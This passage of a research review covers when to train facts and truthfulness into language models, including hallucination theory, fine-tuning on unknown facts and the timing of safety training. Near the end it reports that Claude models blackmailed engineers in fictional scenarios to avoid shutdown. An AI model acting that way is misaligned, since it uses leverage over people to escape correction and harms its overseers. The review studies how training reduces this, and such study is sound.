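In another run, the later training covered people who had already appeared in the training data. At first, 8,000 of the 128,000 people appeared eight times as often as the rest, and the model reached about 50% accuracy on the less frequent group. Further training on that group raised this accuracy to nearly 70%, without the sudden loss of older knowledge.

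Even a weak memory from pretraining may therefore make later teaching easier. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned on the identifier codes of 800 medical terms. The model needed an average of 2.9 passes through the data to learn the codes it already had latent knowledge of, and 11.4 to learn the others. This is a correlation, and the first group of codes may have been easier to learn for other reasons.

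### Protecting facts from later training

Early exposure can also make later learning more durable. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) trained models in three stages. They first trained a 135-million-parameter model on about 10 billion tokens of web text, then on a specialized dataset such as text about music, and finally on text about a different subject, such as chemistry. In some runs, they also mixed part of the music text into the first stage.

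When the second stage continued until the model stopped improving, early exposure made almost no difference to the loss on music text at the end of that stage. But after the chemistry training, models with more early exposure had forgotten less about music.

These models had also seen more music text in total. In a second experiment, the team therefore gave every model one pass through the music text, divided between the first two stages. Saving all of it for the second stage gave the best results right after that stage. After the chemistry training, models that had seen some of the music text during pretraining did better, and Feng and colleagues conclude that the best split lies between the extremes. They also found a benefit from early exposure in 1-billion-parameter models and with other combinations of subjects.

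This is compatible with the Hubble runs, in which early text left no trace, because Feng and colleagues' models trained on the music text again later, and the early exposure affected how they stored it. The team explains this effect with a two-layer linear network, which learns the strongest patterns in its data first. If the network finishes pretraining without a pattern that matters only for music, it can adapt to music only by changing patterns it also uses for other subjects, and chemistry training then overwrites those changes. If it has already learned the music pattern, later chemistry training does not change that pattern.

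In this theory, a pattern of strength *β* in music text has an effective strength of *αβ* during pretraining, where *α* is music's share of the pretraining text. The network learns the pattern only if *αβ* is high enough. A small share can be enough for a strong pattern that appears throughout a subject, but it may not be enough for a fact that appears in only a few documents, much as a fact's frequency can be below the threshold. The experiments measured loss on unseen text from each subject, so they do not show that early exposure protects individual facts.

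*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) also recommends mixing scarce specialized text into pretraining, on the grounds that no batch then consists mostly of that text and the model is less likely to memorize it without generalizing. In Feng and colleagues' smaller models, forgetting fell further when the second stage of training included 1% general text or used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

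### Whether learning gets harder late in training

Neural networks can lose plasticity, the ability to learn new data, as training continues. If this happens to language models during pretraining, a fact that first appears late would be harder to learn, even at a high learning rate.

Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, use the term "primacy bias" for the harm that early data does to later learning. They trained small image classifiers first on pictures with random labels, then on pictures with mostly correct labels. Narrow networks never fully recovered from the random labels, although they were large enough to learn the correct labels well when those came first. In wide networks, the order made almost no difference. The narrow networks also reused more of the same units in both phases, which suggests that they had less unused capacity for the new task.

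Harwani and Zheng trained language models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters. In the first half of training, each model saw English, code, mathematics, German or Finnish. In the second half, all of them saw mostly English. At every size, the models that began with something other than English ended with a higher loss on English.

This comparison is weaker evidence than the one with images, because the models that began with English also saw about twice as much of it. Harwani and Zheng say the models had largely stopped improving by the end of each half, but the extra English may still explain part of the difference. They also gave larger models more data, so the language results do not show that size alone removes the problem.

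A remedy called Exposure Therapy replaces some batches throughout training with text that would otherwise appear mainly in the second half. In 1-billion-parameter models, using English for 30% of batches lowered the final loss on English and the average loss across both kinds of text. This also increased the amount of English, but the lower average loss suggests that mixing itself helps. In separate tests with small text classifiers, smaller models needed more early exposure, up to 20% to 30% of batches.

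Other experiments found no decline in learning. When Zucchet and colleagues repeatedly switched their model from one group of people to another, later groups became easier to learn, until the falling learning rate slowed progress. Chang and colleagues found that the gain per exposure didn't decline either, but they added only a few English passages to the training data of a model already trained on English, while Harwani and Zheng changed the language or subject of most of the data. Facts may therefore be hard to learn late in training only if they are in a language or field that the model has barely seen.

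Some skills seem to require early training. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) trained small models to track items added to and removed from a stack before training them on ordinary text. This early training used about 1% of the training tokens and improved scores by up to 3.9 points on questions that require several steps. Mixing the same data into ordinary pretraining helped far less, and using it afterwards did not help. The benefit appeared when one step depended on another, but not consistently when questions required comparing independent facts, so the early training probably affected how the models used facts more than which ones they stored.

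### Matching the timing to the fact

Timing matters most for facts with tens or hundreds of exposures. It hardly matters for the most common facts, because they come up every few steps. The model will have trained on them recently when the run ends, no matter where the developer places a few extra copies.

| Purpose | Best-supported timing | Main limit of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a long-tail fact in a model that will get no further training | Concentrated late, starting before the learning rate falls far | Best tested on whole texts and subjects |
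| Keep specialized knowledge through later fine-tuning | Some throughout pretraining, the rest in a late phase | No test of single facts |
| Teach a language or field that is otherwise rare in early text | Some from the start, more later | Early mixing also increased the total amount |
| Add entirely new facts after pretraining | Mixed with plenty of old text | Initial losses occur even with replay |
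| Make a model forget sensitive text | Early only | Tested at 1 billion parameters |

The evidence best supports teaching facts late, but mainly for small models tested right after pretraining. A larger model can retain a fact across longer gaps, so spreading the same exposures evenly should reduce its retention less. Even spacing is also safer when the developer does not know what training will follow, provided that the fact appears often enough for the model to build on earlier exposures. Ten exposures spread over 250,000 steps are probably too far apart for a 1-billion-parameter model to do this. For such a fact, it makes more sense to add exposures by rewriting the documents and to place most of the new versions late in the run.

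## When truthfulness should be trained

Truthfulness is a model's tendency to make claims it has good grounds for and to say when it lacks the knowledge to answer. This requires more than stored facts, so the best time to train truthfulness may differ from the best time to teach a rare fact.

### What a truthful answer requires

Suppose someone asks a model for the birthday of a little-known chemist. The model may or may not be able to recall the date. Its internal activity may also differ between dates it can recall and dates it would be guessing. If so, the model may or may not tend to use that difference to say "I don't know" instead of inventing a date.

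A model learns arbitrary facts one at a time, so seeing the chemist's birthday repeatedly does not teach it anyone else's. But it must be able to recognize whether it knows an answer, and say so, even when the question never came up in training. A thousand training examples of admitting ignorance can each concern a different question, so findings on how often a single fact must recur may not apply to them.

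The chemist's birthday is the same for every model, but "I don't know" is the correct response only for a model that can't recall it when asked. This includes a model that has encoded the birthday but can't recall it. An example that teaches a model to answer "I don't know" therefore becomes wrong once the model can recall the fact.

A model's disposition to answer can change while its knowledge stays the same. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gave two OpenAI models the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. They asked the questions first without further instructions, and then with a scoring rule that told the models always to make their best guess:

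| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | Always guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini | Always guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Without the instruction, 43% of GPT-5-mini's answers were right. With it, the model answered many more questions, but only about 9% of the extra answers were right, so it had mostly been declining questions it would have answered wrongly. GPT-5-mini and o4-mini had about the same amount of knowledge, but without the instruction o4-mini gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. A test that counts only right answers would rank o4-mini higher.

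### Why facts seen once lead to false answers

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that pretraining pushes models towards hallucination even if all the training text is true. Their result concerns arbitrary facts that a model can't infer from anything else, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday.

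The proof uses an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the statements in a large sample are facts that occur there only once, then about 20% of the statements in new text from the same source will be facts missing from the sample. A calibrated model, whose probabilities match how often statements occur in such text, must therefore give about 20% of its probability to facts it has never seen. It can't tell which unseen claims are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. With at least 99% probability:

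rate of false statements ≥ *s* − miscalibration − 300 × *F* ÷ *H* − 7 ÷ √*n*

Here *s* is the number of facts that occur exactly once divided by *n*, the number of training documents. *F* is the number of true facts, and *H* is the number of possible false ones. Kalai and Vempala assume that the documents are independent samples from an unchanging source and that each contains at most one such fact. They also assume that the model writes without a prompt and that all unseen claims are, on average, equally likely to be true.

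Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and may say "I don't know". They compare answering with an easier task, judging whether a given response is valid. A model can do this by accepting any response whose probability is above a threshold of 1 ÷ *E*, where *E* is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. On a test that is half true text and half random errors, the two tasks are related as follows:

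rate of false answers ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − *V* ÷ *E* − *δ*

*V* is the largest number of valid responses to any question. The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to responses above the threshold and the share of true text those responses make up.

Suppose a training text contains 100 million true statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them concern people mentioned only once. If questions come from the same source, about 20% of them will concern people missing from the text. For those people, the best a calibrated model can do is give each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects the true date. True statements make up half of the judging test, so these rejections give an error rate of 10%, which doubles to 20%. The right date and "I don't know" are both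 valid, so *V* ÷ *E* is 2/364, or about half a percentage point.

The full theorem for arbitrary facts subtracts another (35 + 6 ln *N*) ÷ √*N* to allow for chance, where *N* is the number of training statements. With 100 million statements, this term is 1.5 percentage points, and a calibrated model must answer falsely at least 18% of the time. With 1 million statements, the minimum falls to about 8%, and with 10,000 the formula gives no useful minimum.

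The 20% is a share of statements, not of people. If the other 80 million statements covered 8 million people ten times each, 71% of the people would appear only once. Users who mostly asked about celebrities would see fewer false answers than the theorem predicts.

### What calibration and abstention change

The theorem does not make hallucination inevitable. Suppose that two models both recall every birthday in the training text but treat missing people differently:

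| Response when the person is missing from the text | False answers | Miscalibration *δ* |
|---|---|---|
| A random date | 19.9% | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 0% | 20 percentage points |

The second model is truthful but miscalibrated, because it predicts "I don't know" where text of this kind would give a date. Next-token training would penalize this heavily. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* describes hallucinations as avoidable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Kalai and colleagues add that a database would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed list of questions and otherwise returned "I don't know".

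Some empirical evidence supports the trade-off. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, reduced hallucination by deliberately miscalibrating models so that they gave more probability to well-learned facts. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning.

The false answers in the birthday example all concern people missing from the text, so the theorem applies even to a model with perfect memory. But real models forget. A single copy of a text had almost no detectable effect on the Hubble models, so a model trained the same way would probably also fail on many people mentioned once. The theorem is also uninformative about facts that occur several times. Kalai and Vempala expect most scholarly references to be in this group, and they suggest limited capacity as one possible reason models still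 invent references.

Xu and colleagues prove in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* that limited memory can cause false answers even when the model has seen every fact. If a model accepts every true claim but stores *R* bits about each, it must also accept at least a share 2^(−*R*) of the false ones. This result holds in the limit where true claims are very rare among the plausible ones. Identifying a birthday exactly takes about 8.5 bits. With only 5 bits per person, the model would accept roughly 11 of the 364 wrong dates. A stricter threshold would reduce these errors, but the model would also reject some true dates.

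Training after pretraining could teach a model to abstain, but the usual tests discourage it. Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. They propose telling the model the penalty for a wrong answer in advance. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *t*. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points.

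In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tried this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more as the stated penalty for a wrong answer rose. But when the penalty was three or nine points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. They still answered too often because they overestimated how often they were right.

### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

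Some researchers suspected that fine-tuning teaches models to invent answers. If a human-written answer contains a fact the model hasn't learned, training on that answer rewards the model for stating something without grounds. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), using a PaLM 2 model and questions about facts from the Wikidata database.

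They first sorted the questions by what the model already knew. For each question, they used ten prompts with different worked examples, and took the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples each time. A fact was "highly known" if the most probable answer was right with every prompt, and "maybe known" if it was right with only some. It was "weakly known" if only random samples were ever right, and "unknown" if no answer was. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size and tested it on other facts:

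| Facts in the fine-tuning set | Accuracy at the best stopping point | Accuracy after 50 passes | Accuracy on highly known facts after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and its accuracy on other facts fell in proportion to the number of unknown facts it learned. Stopping early therefore avoided most of the loss. When half of the facts in the fine-tuning set were unknown, learning them all lowered accuracy by about 4 percentage points. Accuracy also fell, though by less, on kinds of questions that were not in the set. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was learning to give answers it had no basis for.

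They then replaced the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know". After 50 passes, the model answered 56% of the test questions and got 62% of those right. Wrong answers fell from 61% of all questions to 21%, while right answers fell only from 39% to 34%. The model had learned from the examples to abstain on questions it had not trained on.

Later work changed the explanation. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the loss in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. When a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, its accuracy on other facts it had known well fell by about 15 percentage points from its peak. Accuracy on those facts did not fall when the model was trained only on known facts.

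To find the cause of the forgetting, Kaplan and colleagues trained the model on invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some places had names that resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. With a million new facts, accuracy on real places fell by up to 39 points when the names were realistic and by at most 4 when they were codes. With 10,000 facts, names that were partly code caused intermediate losses. The model forgot more when its internal representations of the new names were more similar to those of real cities. The researchers conclude that the main cause is interference between similar facts, and that neither a learned habit of guessing nor a lack of capacity would produce this pattern.

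The experiment is strong evidence about why models lose facts, but weaker evidence about guessing. It tested only questions that the model had reliably answered before fine-tuning, so it would not have shown whether the model became more likely to guess about facts it had not learned. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work in which models responded to unfamiliar questions in the style of the unfamiliar examples from fine-tuning, giving confident answers if those examples contained them.

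Both accounts support the rule that answers taught after pretraining should match what the model already knows. Confident answers to questions the model can't answer may teach it to guess, and the new facts in them may damage its knowledge of old ones. Developers can apply the rule by testing the pretrained model first, keeping the answers it can already give and replacing the rest with "I don't know". According to Gekhman and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3 matched its fine-tuning examples to what it had learned in pretraining. "Maybe known" facts gave the best results, so the rule does not mean using only the facts a model knows best.

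Kaplan and colleagues found a way to limit how much old knowledge a model loses when it does need to learn new facts. They penalized the model for departing from the predictions of an earlier copy, which had learned the question format but not the new facts. This cut the loss of old knowledge from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. Updating only the attention layers also preserved old knowledge, but the model then learned almost none of the new facts.

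### Safety training at different points in pretraining

The rule for fine-tuning doesn't settle whether some truthfulness training should begin earlier. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied the timing of safety training, which is related. They pretrained four models, each with 1.7 billion parameters, on 600 billion tokens each. Three models saw only safe text until safety text was introduced, after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens. The fourth saw only safe text throughout.

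The safety text came from harmful web pages. A language model rewrote some of them to explain the danger while keeping the information, and turned the worst into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. Other pages kept their content but had a special warning marker inserted throughout. The team also trained models without the markers.

They generated text in two ways. Ordinary sampling picks each token at random from the ten most probable. SafeBeam develops ten continuations at once and discards the half in which the warning marker is most likely to come next. The main measure was how often a model complied with harmful requests:

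| Test | Safest start with ordinary sampling | Safest start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After harmless fine-tuning on mathematics | About 20% | 0% |
| With text optimized to break the model's refusals | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

Immediately after pretraining, the model that had seen only safe text was the least safe with ordinary sampling. The differences between starting points were clearest after the mathematics training, which can erode refusals though it is unrelated to safety. The paper is inconsistent about which starting point worked best with ordinary sampling in that test. The abstract gives 20% to 60%, the main text about 20%, and a caption 0% or 20%.

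Sam and colleagues suggest that a short delay lets a model learn language and general knowledge before it learns what to refuse. SafeBeam depends on a reliable link between the marker and harmful content, which may take all of pretraining to build. In support, they found that safe and harmful text were easiest to tell apart in the models' internal activity when pretraining included the marked text from the start. They did not test either explanation directly.

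Models that started on safety text earlier also saw more of it. Sam and colleagues reply that safety did not rise steadily with the amount. This is a fair answer for ordinary sampling, but with SafeBeam the model that had seen the most safety text was the safest in three of the four tests, so the amount could explain its advantage. The error ranges for compliance come from sampling the same models repeatedly, so the models might rank differently after another pretraining run.

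The schedule also affected factual recall. On TriviaQA, the models scored 12.7% with a start at 0%, 10.0% at 20% and 5.8% at 60%. With safe text only, they scored 6.0%. Sam and colleagues attribute the better scores on their capability tests to the quality of the rewritten text.

None of these tests measured truthfulness, and a model that refuses every dangerous request can still make up people's birthdays. Developers can also label harmful text before training begins, because harmfulness is a property of the text, but no one can label in advance which facts a model will know, since that depends on the model.

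### Whether a disposition carries over to new situations

A disposition to be truthful is useful only if it extends beyond the training examples. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this problem for a different disposition in *Teaching Claude Why*. Anthropic's Claude models, like other developers' models, had sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down.

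Training on similar scenarios brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but in situations far from its training examples, it still misbehaved much more often than later models. Anthropic got better generalization by training models to give thoughtful advice to users who faced ethical dilemmas, so that the user, not the AI, had to make the choice. According to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a summary of the work, 3 million tokens of this advice improved the test score as much as 85 million tokens of scenarios like those in the test. Training on good responses cut blackmail from 22% to 15%, and to 3% when the responses also included the ethical reasoning behind them.

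Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and on stories about well-behaved AI. This reduced misbehaviour by more than a factor of three. What the examples taught apparently mattered more than their number or how closely they matched the test. By contrast, a model can't learn an arbitrary fact from text about other subjects, however good or plentiful that text is.

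A less encouraging result comes from OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, which describes mid-training a model on documents that Tice and colleagues had used to make models less aligned. The model behaved worse in situations close to those in the documents, but this effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. On more realistic chat and agent tests, models trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored similarly.

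These studies measured behaviour in dilemmas and on alignment tests, not whether a model admits that it doesn't know a date. Pretraining could also teach a model which sources are reliable, which would help when accounts in the corpus conflict. Allen-Zhu and Li took a small step in that direction with a special marker, which helped a model store the biographies that carried it. But their irrelevant biographies were not false, so the experiment did not test whether a marker helps a model prefer true statements to false ones.

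### From the start, after knowledge has formed, or throughout

One argument for training truthfulness from the start is that habits a model forms while learning facts may be harder to remove with later training. The best evidence for this is indirect. SafeBeam worked best in most tests when the marked text was there from the beginning, and early mixing helped Feng and colleagues' models keep specialized knowledge through later fine-tuning. The main objection is that early examples of admitting ignorance soon go out of date, because the model keeps learning. A writer's admission of not knowing someone's birthday also doesn't show whether the model knows it. Kalai and colleagues' analysis implies that even an error-free corpus full of such admissions would not prevent most hallucinations. Early training therefore seems better suited to lessons that don't depend on what the model knows, such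 as how reliable a source is.

The most direct evidence supports training for truthfulness after the model's knowledge has formed, because developers can then test what the model knows and choose examples to match. Gekhman and colleagues' model gave about a third as many wrong answers after this kind of training. The main objection is that what the model learns may apply narrowly or be easy to undo. Sam and colleagues cite earlier findings that safety training often affects only the first few tokens of a response, and that harmless fine-tuning can weaken it. Truthfulness training can also become outdated. If later fine-tuning makes the model forget some facts, it should start saying "I don't know" to questions it used to answer correctly. Developers would have to test the model again after each stage and update the examples.

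Truthfulness training could instead run throughout, with general lessons early and examples of admitting ignorance that change as the model learns. *Model Spec Midtraining*, which Anthropic published in May 2026, offers some support for combining stages. It found that training a model to understand the document describing its intended behaviour improved how it generalized from later alignment training. OpenAI's finding that the effects of mid-training tend to fade is evidence against relying on the early lessons. Keeping the examples up to date would also take a lot of compute. Gekhman and colleagues needed 170 answers to classify each question, or more than 15 million for their whole dataset, and a developer would have to repeat this at every update. Between updates, outdated examples would train the model to deny knowing facts it had just learned.
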